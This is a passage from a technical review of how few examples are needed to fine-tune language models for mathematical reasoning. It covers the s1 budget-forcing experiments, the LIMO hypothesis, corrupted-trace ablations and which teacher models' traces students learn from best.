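The prompts worked poorly because the model could not count its own tokens reliably, and because it responded to a lower limit on steps by writing longer steps. For resampling, the team drew complete solutions until one fell under the token limit, which took an average of 655 tries at the tightest limit of 3,500 tokens. Surprisingly, accuracy fell as the limit rose. The researchers suspect that the model tends to write short solutions when it is on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, longer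 traces are not more accurate in general, even if prolonging a particular trace sometimes helps.

The gain from "Wait" runs out quickly. The team blocked the end of thinking two, four and six times, and accuracy had flattened by the sixth. Blocking it too often can make the model repeat itself in a loop. The context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, also limits how far its reasoning can be extended. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further limitation, which is that all the extra computation goes into a single line of reasoning. If the model misreads the problem early on, it can recover only by correcting the error within that same trace, because there is no alternative attempt to use instead.

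Which word is added seems to matter little. With two forced extensions, "Wait" scored 53.3% on AIME24, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word each scored 50.0%, a difference of one problem. "Hmm" matched "Wait" on the other two tests. Extending without adding a word lowered the MATH500 score from 93.0% to 90.2%.

### Does "Wait" make the model think better?

Some points on the upward curve in the s1 paper come from cutting the model's thinking short, and others from prolonging it. Wu examined the two separately and found that the curve came mostly from the cutting. A model that does worse when interrupted has a positive Scaling score even if extra thinking never helps it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produced the same kind of curve without fine-tuning on s1K, so the curve is weak evidence of what the 1,000 examples did.

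When Wu added "Wait" up to seven times, s1's answers to most problems stayed the same. The score was fairly steady up to four additions, then fluctuated because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. Even in the steady range, adding one "Wait" led it to solve one problem, and adding two led it to solve a different one instead. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell when to stop. This also affects how to read the 56.7%, which is the best score from several settings on the same 30 problems.

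Wu tested four other models by prompting them to continue after "Wait", which differs slightly from budget forcing. The first "Wait" left between 70% and 99% of their answers unchanged. After the second, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time, sometimes after writing that it would check its work. *Oops, Wait* (2026) suggests one reason. It distinguishes a "wait" before the answer's probability jumps, when the model is still reconsidering its approach, from one after the jump, when the model only rechecks the result. Budget forcing adds the word when the model is ready to answer, so it probably prompts only a recheck much of the time.

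Budget forcing has had mixed results on other models and tasks. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that it raised a small model's score on the English AIME by 20 points, but raised its scores in other languages by an average of only 1.94 points. In *SkillFactory* (2025), budget forcing improved three models' scores on a number puzzle by 1.2 to 5.3 points, partly by breaking the models out of repetitive loops. On the other tasks, the changes ranged from −2.3 to +1.9 points. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), it modestly raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's scores in mathematics but lowered its scores on a science test. The model's answers rarely changed after the first few extensions.

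More recent work is even less favourable. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) applied "Wait" to responses that were very short or lacked a final answer. This lowered accuracy for every model that the experimenters had not deliberately damaged. The drops were between 1.1 and 2.5 points, apart from one that was larger. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), forced extensions added about 2,600 tokens to the average response at a limit of roughly 64,000 tokens, but accuracy on AIME and GPQA Diamond had stopped rising by the time the limit reached 16,000.

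### Would any 1,000 examples have worked?

To test their selection method, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on four other datasets from the same pool: a random thousand examples, a thousand spread evenly over the domains regardless of difficulty, the thousand with the longest traces, and the full pool of about 59,000, which includes s1K. They capped every model, including s1, at around 30,000 thinking tokens so that it would answer even if it got stuck in a loop.

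The table gives each score and, in brackets, a 95% interval for its difference from s1K's score in percentage points. To get the intervals, the team resampled the test questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. They paired the two models' results on each question to account for questions that are hard for both models.

| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
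|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 random | 36.7% (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6% (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0% (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1,000 diverse | 26.7% (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2% (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6% (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| 1,000 longest | 33.3% (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4% (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6% (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8% (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1% (−6.6 to 8.6) |

On AIME24, the random set scored 13.3 points below s1K, the diverse set 23.3 points below and the longest set 16.7 points below, an average loss of 17.8 points. The paper's introduction gives the average loss as "around −30%", which makes sense only as a rough relative figure, since 17.8 points is 36% of s1K's score.

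These results favour the team's selection on AIME24, where the intervals for the random and diverse sets lie entirely below zero. The evidence is weaker on the other tests. On GPQA Diamond, every interval includes zero, and the longest traces scored slightly higher than s1K. The intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for how scores might change with a different random thousand examples or a second training run on the same examples. Later experiments test more directly whether careful selection beats random choice.

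Almost any thousand long traces seem to have been enough for the easier problems in MATH500. Every set of a thousand raised the original model's score from 84.0% to at least 90.4%, so even the worst set produced about 70% of s1K's gain. Performance on the harder problems in AIME24 seems to have depended on which examples the model saw. Fine-tuning on the diverse set left the score at 26.7%, the same as before, though AIME24 has only 30 problems, so this evidence is limited.

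Training on the full pool took 394 chip-hours, more than 50 times as many as training on s1K. The resulting model solved one more problem than the s1K model on both AIME24 and GPQA Diamond, and one fewer on MATH500. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the extra data brought no substantial gain. But the interval for the AIME24 difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so their data are also compatible with a substantial gain. The experiment shows that training on s1K produced similar scores with far less compute, but it doesn't establish which dataset makes the better model.

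### s1.1: the same questions with a different teacher

The team later trained s1.1 on the same 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. The team graded 63.0% of the new traces as correct. The scores below come from the team's model page, published under the name simplescaling. Both s1 models used budget forcing, with "Wait" added up to four times. AIME 2025 I is the first of that year's two AIME contests and has 15 problems.

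| Model | AIME24 | AIME 2025 I | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (Gemini traces) | 56.7% | 26.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| s1.1 (DeepSeek-R1 traces) | 56.7% | 60.0% | 95.4% | 63.6% |
| r1-distill (800,000 examples) | 72.6% | 46.1% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Switching the teacher to DeepSeek-R1 made no difference on AIME24, but s1.1 solved 9 of the 15 AIME problems from 2025, compared with 4 for s1. It also did somewhat better on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. None of these differences is conclusive alone, but together they suggest that the content of the traces matters as well as the choice of questions. The improvement might come from DeepSeek-R1's solutions being more accurate or from some other difference in how it writes them.

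Because s1.1 and r1-distill learned from the same teacher, they make a fairer comparison than s1 and r1-distill. With 1,000 examples and the help of budget forcing, s1.1 scored higher on three of the four tests but 15.9 points lower on AIME24. These scores don't show how much the other 799,000 examples contributed.

### Did fine-tuning "activate" an existing ability?

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that s1 succeeded because pretraining, which covers trillions of tokens, already includes a great deal of reasoning. On this view, "the ability to perform reasoning is already present in our model", and fine-tuning "just activates it". They compare this to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis, and the LIMO study reached a similar view within weeks. Yang's dissertation makes the stronger claim that if 1,000 examples are enough, reasoning "must already be latent in the pretrained weights",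 and fine-tuning only teaches the model to set it out as an explicit chain of thought.

As with LIMA, this assumes that 1,000 examples are too few to teach the ability, and the s1 experiments did not test that assumption. They also started from an instruct model, so even if the model had the ability before training on s1K, the ability may not have come from pretraining.

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model already solved 84.0% of MATH500, so 26 minutes of training on s1K cannot have taught it most of the mathematics it uses. It is unclear what the training changed on harder problems, where the model improved most. The team sampled 64 solutions per problem from the original Qwen model and took the most common answer, but this scored lower than s1. It is therefore unlikely that s1 merely gives the answers Qwen already gave most often. But a majority vote finds a correct answer only if it is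 more common than any wrong one, so Qwen may still have occasionally produced some of s1's correct solutions.

Yang adds that if reasoning is latent, even crude control over how long a model thinks should change its performance without further training. The results of budget forcing fit this prediction, but they also fit almost any account of how s1 learned, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem will do worse if a program interrupts it.

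Besides encouraging longer thinking, the examples included traces of how Gemini, a stronger model, approached the questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had answered at least 616 of them incorrectly. With budget forcing, s1 came within one problem of Gemini's score on AIME24. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from Gemini's methods rather than from an ability Qwen already had.

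## What does LIMO say a model must already know?

*LIMO* (2025), by the research group GAIR-NLP, argues that a model such as Qwen already has the knowledge it needs for complex reasoning, and sets out conditions under which a few examples should be enough to bring that reasoning out. The group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the s1 team also used, first on 817 examples and later on a new set of 800.

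### The hypothesis and its two conditions

The LIMO ("less is more") hypothesis is that a few well-designed demonstrations can bring out complex reasoning in a subject that pretraining has covered thoroughly. The model must already have the relevant knowledge, which for a contest problem in number theory might include facts about remainders and the usual techniques for using them. The examples, which LIMO calls "cognitive templates", must then show how to use that knowledge over a long solution. One example might show how to try small cases, guess a pattern, and drop the guess when a larger case contradicts it.

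LIMO also claims that the threshold for bringing out complex reasoning depends on these two conditions, not on how complex the task is. This implies that a few hundred examples should work for very hard problems as well as easy ones, provided the model knows the material.

LIMO's hypothesis gives the examples a larger role than LIMA's, in which fine-tuning mostly teaches a format. A model may know every fact that a problem requires and still fail because it organises a long attempt poorly. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a new procedure under LIMO's hypothesis, as long as a few hundred examples can convey it. If LIMO is right, it makes a stronger case that the model already had the knowledge than that it already had the reasoning ability.

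### The first version, February 2025

The team started from tens of millions of problems, drawn from NuminaMath, past AIME contests, the MATH dataset and other sources. They discarded any that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, could solve in a few attempts. Stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, then tried the remaining problems several times, and the team kept those with low success rates. Finally, they sampled across areas of mathematics, which left 817 problems.

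The solutions came from official answers, human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the s1 team, the LIMO team kept only solutions with correct answers. They read these together and decided what the best ones had in common: more detail at the difficult steps, gradual explanation of new ideas, and very frequent checking. They then used fixed rules and language models to select solutions with these features.

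The table shows the scores before and after full fine-tuning on the 817 examples.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, first version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| AMC23 (American school contest) | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 45.3% | 66.8% |
| CHMath (Chinese school contest) | 27.3% | 75.4% |
| Gaokao (Chinese university entrance exam) | 72.1% | 81.0% |
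| Kaoyan (Chinese graduate school entrance exam) | 48.2% | 73.4% |
| GradeSchool (elementary mathematics, in Chinese) | 56.7% | 76.2% |
| Minerva (includes undergraduate science) | 41.2% | 44.9% |
| GPQA | 48.0% | 66.7% |

LIMO's average of 72.8% was also higher than the same Qwen model's average after training on either of two datasets with at least 100,000 examples.

The size of the AIME24 gain depends on the starting score. LIMO reports a gain of 41 points, with scores averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The gain would be about 30 points if measured from the 26.7% that s1 reports for the same Qwen model. When a long response from their own model ended in repetition, the LIMO team extracted the most likely final answer, which may have raised some scores slightly.

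The best evidence for the first condition comes from the tests that least resemble the training data. The examples were all mathematics problems and none was in Chinese, yet the model improved on all four Chinese tests and gained 18.7 points on GPQA, which covers graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. The examples can't have taught it the biology or the Chinese. However, it gained only 3.7 points on Minerva, which has undergraduate science questions. The reason for this difference is unclear. GPQA's multiple-choice format may partly explain it. Qwen may also have known more of the material in GPQA, but we can't check this from the scores alone.

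### The revised version, July 2025

GAIR-NLP released a new dataset and model on 30 July 2025. This time the team started with 2,125 problems, scored and ranked the solutions, and kept 800 examples. The new model scored 63.3% on AIME24 and 95.6% on MATH500.

An independent test gave a similar result. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ran the revised model 80 times on each of four 30-problem contests.

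| Contest | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 61.9% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 54.1% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 34.7% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| BrUMO 2025 | 65.1% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

On AIME24, the same model with the same settings solved from 14 to 22 problems across runs. The standard deviation between runs was 5.9 points, so an average over 16 runs would typically be off by about 1.5 points. The 6.2-point difference between the two LIMO versions is probably too large to come from chance in sampling alone. It could still have a cause other than better selection, since the team changed both the problems and the solutions.

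GAIR-NLP reported that the first version scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, a contest held the same month that version came out. The problems were therefore too new to have been in the examples or in Qwen's pretraining. The score is well below the 57.1% on AIME24, but high enough to show that the model had not simply memorised old contests.

### Do better solutions and harder problems help?

The team tested the second condition by varying the solutions while keeping the problems fixed. For 500 of the LIMO problems, they collected solutions from people and models and sorted them into five grades. Solutions in the top grade had clear, well-explained steps and thorough checking. Those in the bottom grade listed basic steps with little explanation and rarely included any checking. The team then trained a separate model on each grade.

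Scores fell with each step down in solution quality, with a gap between the best and worst grades of about 15 points on AIME24 and 12 on MATH500. The problems were the same, so the solutions must have caused the difference, but the grades combine several features. A solution with more explanation and checking, for example, is usually longer too. The team graded solutions without regard to their source, but if the top grade contained mostly model-written solutions and the bottom grade mostly human ones, the experiment partly compared model-written solutions with human ones. The result fits the idea of cognitive templates, but it also fits any account in which a model learns from the content of its examples.

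To test the effect of problem difficulty, the team built three sets of 500 problems: easy ones from levels 1 and 2 of MATH, harder ones from levels 3 to 5, and past AIME problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. The model trained on AIME problems reached 51.5% on AIME24, a gain of 16 points from the choice of problems alone. It also did best on MATH500, with 91.2%.

By these figures, the model trained on the easiest set scores about 35% on AIME24, roughly twice the original Qwen score. So more than half of the total gain came from solutions to problems far easier than those in the test. The rest may be due to something other than difficulty itself, because past AIME problems closely resemble the test and harder problems lead models to write longer solutions.

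Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested the effect of problem difficulty while keeping solution lengths similar. They generated solutions with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, and divided problems into three levels by how often QwQ solved them. For each level, they fine-tuned a model on 50 correct solutions, five for each of ten problems. The solutions averaged between 3,300 and 3,900 tokens at each level. On 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT contests, the models scored 21.2% after training on easy problems, 21.0% after medium ones and 19.4% after hard ones.

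Difficulty made little difference here, which suggests that longer solutions explain part of LIMO's 16 points. It is hard to tell how large a part, because Du and colleagues' problems all ranged roughly from AIME level to the national olympiad. Even their easy set was much harder than levels 1 and 2 of MATH.

### The same examples on an older model

To test the first condition, the LIMO team fine-tuned two models on the first version's 817 examples. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have the same architecture and number of weights, but Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME24 and Qwen2.5 scored 57.1%.

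A gap of 47 points is far too large to be due to chance. It shows that 817 good examples are not enough by themselves and that the success of fine-tuning on so few depends heavily on the model, as the LIMO hypothesis predicts. It also counts against a simple version of the rival view, in which the examples teach reasoning to any sufficiently large model.

The comparison between the two Qwen models doesn't show that mathematical knowledge made the difference. Hariri and colleagues point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that comparisons between released models are confounded because the models may differ in several ways at once, including their supervision and reasoning style. Both Qwen models had already been trained as assistants, and the newer one may also have been trained to write out solutions step by step. More code in pretraining might help a model keep track of a long argument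 without adding any mathematical facts. Pretraining on better text might also make a model learn faster from new examples. In that case the newer model would have gained more because it learned more from the 817 examples, which is nearly the opposite of what LIMO concludes.

### How could anyone tell that the knowledge was missing?

LIMO does not measure a model's knowledge separately from the performance that knowledge is meant to explain. One can attribute good reasoning after fine-tuning to knowledge the model already had and poor reasoning to missing knowledge, so no score can count against the hypothesis.

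Results from smaller models illustrate the problem. Du and colleagues found that training on as few as 20 QwQ traces raised Qwen2.5-32B to 17.1% on their test, compared with 11.7% for a much larger model that had not learned to write long chains of thought. They started from the base model, so the effect did not require earlier training as an assistant. But when they trained the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 on the same data, neither did better than the much larger model. In one comparison in *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), a small model scored 58.8% on MATH after training on LIMO's data and 44.2% after training on a lower-quality dataset, but it stayed below 5% on AIME24 with either. Small models may not know enough mathematics, or they may know it but lose track of a solution that runs to thousands of tokens.

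The claim about task complexity has the same weakness. The revised LIMO model scored 61.9% on AIME24 but only 34.7% on HMMT 2025. If complexity doesn't matter, HMMT must require knowledge that Qwen lacks, but it seems at least as likely that its problems take more steps, or steps that are harder to find. The weakness is greater outside mathematics. *LIMI* (2025) extends "less is more" to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, and reports 73.5% on the AgencyBench test, against 45.1% for GLM-4.5, the best of the other models. It would be hard even to list what a model needs to know for such tasks.

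Researchers could avoid this circularity by measuring knowledge before fine-tuning. They might ask the model separately for each fact and technique that a test problem requires, then use its answers to predict which problems it will solve after training. It would count against the hypothesis if the model often answered these questions correctly but still failed the problems after training on good examples, or answered them incorrectly but solved the problems anyway.

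They could also supply the knowledge they think is missing. If Qwen1.5 fails for lack of a theorem, putting the theorem in the prompt should help the fine-tuned model a lot. Further pretraining on mathematical text, followed by the same 817 examples, would test this more broadly, although that text would probably contain worked solutions as well as facts.

The cleanest experiment would be to pretrain two models that differ only in how much mathematics their pretraining data contains, train both identically as assistants, and fine-tune both on the LIMO examples. This would be expensive, because results from smaller Qwen models suggest that the effect may not appear in models small enough to pretrain cheaply. The experiment would also need two kinds of mathematical text, one that states facts and one that works through problems. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from practice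 at reasoning during pretraining rather than from knowledge.

### Can people write the traces directly?

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model attempts problems many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The LIMO team regards this as a search for good reasoning traces that takes a lot of compute. If people knew what a good trace looked like, they could write one directly and skip the search.

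LIMO does not demonstrate this, because it relied on models that had already benefited from the search. DeepSeek had done that search when it trained R1 with reinforcement learning, and R1 supplied many of LIMO's candidate solutions. For the experiment on difficulty, the LIMO team used R1 for every solution and described R1's solutions as the highest quality available.

Du and colleagues tried to do without it. They asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics contests to solve 50 problems and record their thinking in great detail. The volunteers revised the solutions three times, first adding headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then working through special cases near the start, and finally rearranging the steps into the order in which a solver might discover them. The team also had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not normally write long chains of thought, produce thousands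 of solutions in an exploratory style. They fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on each set and averaged its scores over 64 attempts at each test problem.

| Training data | Examples | Average length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, four versions | 50 | 2,679 to 3,171 | 3.9% to 5.5% |
| Final human version, edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 to 2,591 | 7.8% to 10.0% |
| Solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, some with later edits | 2,499 to 4,953 | 1,162 to 1,406 | 11.1% to 12.4% |
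| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% |

The human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's, so length can't explain most of the gap. Revising the solutions didn't help, since the first of the four versions scored highest. Du and colleagues suspect that the solutions were harder to learn from because the volunteers wrote in different styles, and they still expect that carefully written human traces could work. QwQ's traces may also have been unusually easy for a Qwen model to imitate.

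This is only one attempt, with 50 problems, so it doesn't prove that people can't write such traces. But the volunteers' solutions were detailed, clearly structured and gradual in explaining ideas, much as the LIMO team recommends. If they were still poor cognitive templates, the team's description leaves out something that makes a template work. Judging templates by the scores they produce would make the second condition as circular as the first. Reinforcement learning seems to have produced something in these traces that people have not yet been able to write themselves.

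## Which properties of the examples matter?

A reasoning trace includes a final answer, the calculations leading to it, phrases such as "wait", and steps ordered so that each builds on earlier ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged these parts one at a time and trained a separate model on each damaged dataset.

### Damaging one ingredient at a time

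The team started from 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview on contest mathematics, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model the s1 and LIMO teams used. The team had more than four times as many examples as either s1 or LIMO, so the results may not carry over exactly to a thousand.

To change the content, the team used traces that ended in wrong answers, replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words like "wait". To change the structure, they had a language model divide each trace into steps, starting a new step wherever the trace contained backtracking, a check or a change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. The structural changes applied only to the thinking, not to the written-up solution that followed.

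The table below shows two of the changes made to a shortened version of a trace from Li and colleagues' paper. The problem is to find how many integers n make the square root of (log n² − (log n)²)/(log n − 3) a real number, with logarithms to base 10.

| Correct trace | About 70% of digits replaced | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Let x = log n. The fraction is x(2 − x)/(x − 3), which can't be negative. | Let x = log n. The fraction is x(2 − x)/(x − 8), which can't be negative. | But wait, was n = 100 counted twice? No, so the answer is 901. |
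| The sign can change at n = 1, 100 and 1000. | The sign can change at n = 6, 140 and 7302. | At n = 10 the fraction is −1/2, so that range fails. |
| At n = 10 the fraction is −1/2, so that range fails. | At n = 57 the fraction is −1/9, so that range fails. | From 100 to 999 there are 900 values. With n = 1, that makes 901. |
| At n = 300 it is about 2.26, so that range works. | At n = 381 it is about 7.06, so that range works. | Let x = log n. The fraction is x(2 − x)/(x − 3), which can't be negative. |
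| From 100 to 999 there are 900 values. With n = 1, that makes 901. | From 420 to 919 there are 357 values. With n = 1, that makes 684. | At n = 300 it is about 2.26, so that range works. |
| But wait, was n = 100 counted twice? No, so the answer is 901. | But wait, was n = 175 counted twice? No, so the answer is 238. | The sign can change at n = 1, 100 and 1000. |

The trace in the middle column still reads like an attempt at the problem, even though it is full of false statements. Every statement in the right-hand column is true, but the trace starts by checking a result that appears only in a later step.

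| Training data | Average of four tests | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% | 84.8% | 16.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% | 89.2% | 40.0% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 88.6% | 30.0% |
| All keyword sentences removed | 63.0% | 86.6% | 33.3% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% | 85.6% | 30.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 81.8% | 23.3% |
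| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 79.2% | 13.3% |
| All steps replaced with others | 44.5% | 77.0% | 10.0% |

The other two tests are AMC23 and OlympiadBench. The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%. Compared with 54.2%, training on fully shuffled traces left the model's average about the same, and training on fully deleted ones lowered it.

Training on traces with wrong answers produced about three-quarters of the gain from training on correct ones. The true loss may be smaller, because AIME24 and AMC23 have only 70 problems between them, which alone gives each average a standard error of almost 3 points. Removing 20% of the keyword sentences also appeared to do more harm than removing 50%, which is probably due to chance. On MATH500, the larger test, wrong answers lowered the score by 0.6 points and shuffling lowered it by 7.4.

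### Does content matter so little?

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact, but the collapse to 2.7% shows that this holds only up to a point. Arithmetic suggests why the collapse comes so late. If the team replaces 70% of the digits at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are untouched and a tenth of the replacements are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learned these proportions exactly would still give the right digit the highest probability. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the model learns to write numbers at random.

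The digit experiment shows that a model can learn despite a lot of random noise, but the numbers may still matter. Consistent errors, such as the same false rule in every trace, might do much more harm.

The shortness of the examples may also have caused the deletion result. Deleting all the thinking steps left only a short solution in each example, and the trained model's average response on AIME24 fell from 13,088 tokens to 620. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary short solutions, its four scores averaged about 44%, well below the original model's average. Training on short solutions therefore seems to harm this model even when the solutions are intact.

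Shuffling is better evidence because the responses stayed long, averaging 18,054 tokens on AIME24. They also contained more words like "wait" than responses from the model trained on correct traces. Over 92% began with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. The model had picked up the phrasing of careful reasoning without reasoning any better, so length and characteristic phrases probably don't explain the gains from correct traces.

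In the shuffled traces, earlier steps don't support later ones. This is partly a matter of content too, because a model trained on these traces learns to state results that haven't been established. The order and logic of the steps seem to account for most of the effect, and the model seems able to fill in much of the detail itself.

It is less clear whether the same holds for much smaller datasets. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yang's group in which fine-tuning on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. They take this to suggest that fine-tuning may mainly teach a format. If so, the format has to include how one reasoning step leads to the next.

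### Traces that resemble the student's own output

Models can even learn more from wrong solutions written by a stronger model than from correct ones written by people. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small base models on correct solutions by people, correct solutions by a stronger model, or wrong solutions by a stronger model. On MATH500, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B reached 17% and 19% after training on the human solutions, no better than with four worked examples in the prompt. Both reached 23% after training on the correct model-written solutions, and the wrong ones also led to higher scores than the human solutions.

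The team suggests that model-written text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student model would write. As evidence, the training loss started lower on model-written solutions, and results improved when a model paraphrased the human solutions. A paraphrase may also spell out steps that the original skipped, so the improvement may not be due to wording alone.

Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target.

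| Student | Wrong traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

The students could solve almost none of these Countdown puzzles before training. This suggests that errors in the examples do less harm when the student already has much of the skill, though the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, a wrong solution to a school problem may still contain many correct steps, but a wrong Countdown solution never shows a successful search. Chandra and colleagues report each model's highest test score during training, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would in normal use.

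If familiarity matters, the strongest model may not be the best teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models (the teachers) solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models (the students) on each teacher's solutions. They repeated the whole process three times. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for some of the teachers and two of the students.

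| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Llama-3.1-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 40.7% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 51.8% | 28.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 52.0% | 27.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 35.2% | 14.5% |

A teacher with 4 billion weights did at least as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. But the traces that were easiest for the student to predict were not the best either. Of six teachers compared for Qwen2.5-7B, Magistral-Small produced the most predictable traces and GPT-OSS-20B the least predictable. The student learned more from Qwen3-8B's traces, which were in between, than from either.

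Yang and colleagues argue that a good trace contains steps that the student would rarely choose but would still consider. They measure this with two numbers for each token. Surprisal is the amount that the token would add to the student's training loss, and rank is the token's place in the student's list of candidates. Dividing rank by surprisal gives a ratio that is lowest for the tokens they want:

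- A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 has a surprisal of 0.11 and a ratio of 9.5. The student would have written it anyway.
- A token with probability 0.1 and rank 2 has a surprisal of 2.3 and a ratio of 0.9. It is unexpected but plausible.
- A token with probability 0.001 and rank 100 has a surprisal of 6.9 and a ratio of 14.5. It is foreign to the student.

For a whole trace, the team divides the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals. Sorting the teachers by this ratio gave nearly the same order as sorting them by their students' performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

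The fit between teacher and student explains only part of this. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher and GPT-OSS-120B the second worst for all five students, so some traces may be poor training material for any model. *TraceForge* (2026) proposes a more direct comparison that keeps the teacher's answer but replaces its trace with one in the style of the student's model family.

Which examples work best can also depend on the test. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a question-answering dataset, once with the model's own traces and once with only the answers. Neither version was better on both the original task and a second benchmark.

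### Which steps can a trace do without?

Li and colleagues deleted steps regardless of their purpose. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, removed only steps that seemed to contribute little. They sorted the steps in the s1 and LIMO traces into those that move the solution forward and those that check a result, try another method or correct an error. They kept every step of the first type, which made up 71% of the tokens in the s1 traces and 60% in the traces from the first version of LIMO.

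To decide which of the other steps to remove, they measured how much each one helped a model predict the answer. The score for a step is

log(perplexity of the answer without the step / perplexity with it)

If removing a check raises the perplexity from 1.20 to 1.21, the score is 0.008 and the check is a good candidate for removal. If removing a correction raises it from 1.20 to 3, the score is 0.92 and the correction should stay. The team removed the lowest-scoring steps and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rest.

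| Training set | AIME24: original traces | AIME24: pruned traces | Change in response length on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 37.9% | 42.1% | −29% |
| LIMO, first version | 56.7% | 63.3% | −15% |
| LIMO, revised version | 66.3% | 71.2% | −12% |

Accuracy also rose on AMC23 and GPQA Diamond for all three datasets, by 0.9 to 4 points. Each gain is small for tests of this size, but accuracy fell in none of the nine comparisons. Xiao and colleagues trained the pruned models themselves but downloaded the originals, so small differences in training could have contributed to the gains.

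The results suggest that at least some of the frequent checking the LIMO team preferred was excessive. They don't show that checking is useless, because the pruning kept the checks that made the answer easier to predict. Yu and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly found that removing repetitive steps improved performance, while keeping mistaken steps could help a model learn to correct itself.

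The best length for a trace is less clear. Yu and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2025), who found that length mattered more than the difficulty of the problem, and Wu and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy first rose with length and then fell. Yu and colleagues warn that many such findings are only correlations, since longer traces often also have a different structure, come from a different teacher or involve harder problems.

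### Adding irrelevant text to the questions

The prompts also matter, even though the loss doesn't cover them. *Input-Time Scaling* added a short description of a persona to each question and left the traces unchanged. The persona was related to the question, unrelated to it, or from a randomly chosen field. The researchers added personas during training, during testing, both or neither, using LIMO's examples and 1,000 barely filtered ones from OpenThoughts, a much larger collection. The table averages Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's scores over the three kinds of persona and four tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and GPQA.

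| Where the extra text appeared | LIMO examples | OpenThoughts examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61.6% | 68.8% |
| Testing only | 56.9% | 67.8% |
| Training only | 63.9% | 57.7% |
| Training and testing | 63.8% | 74.0% |

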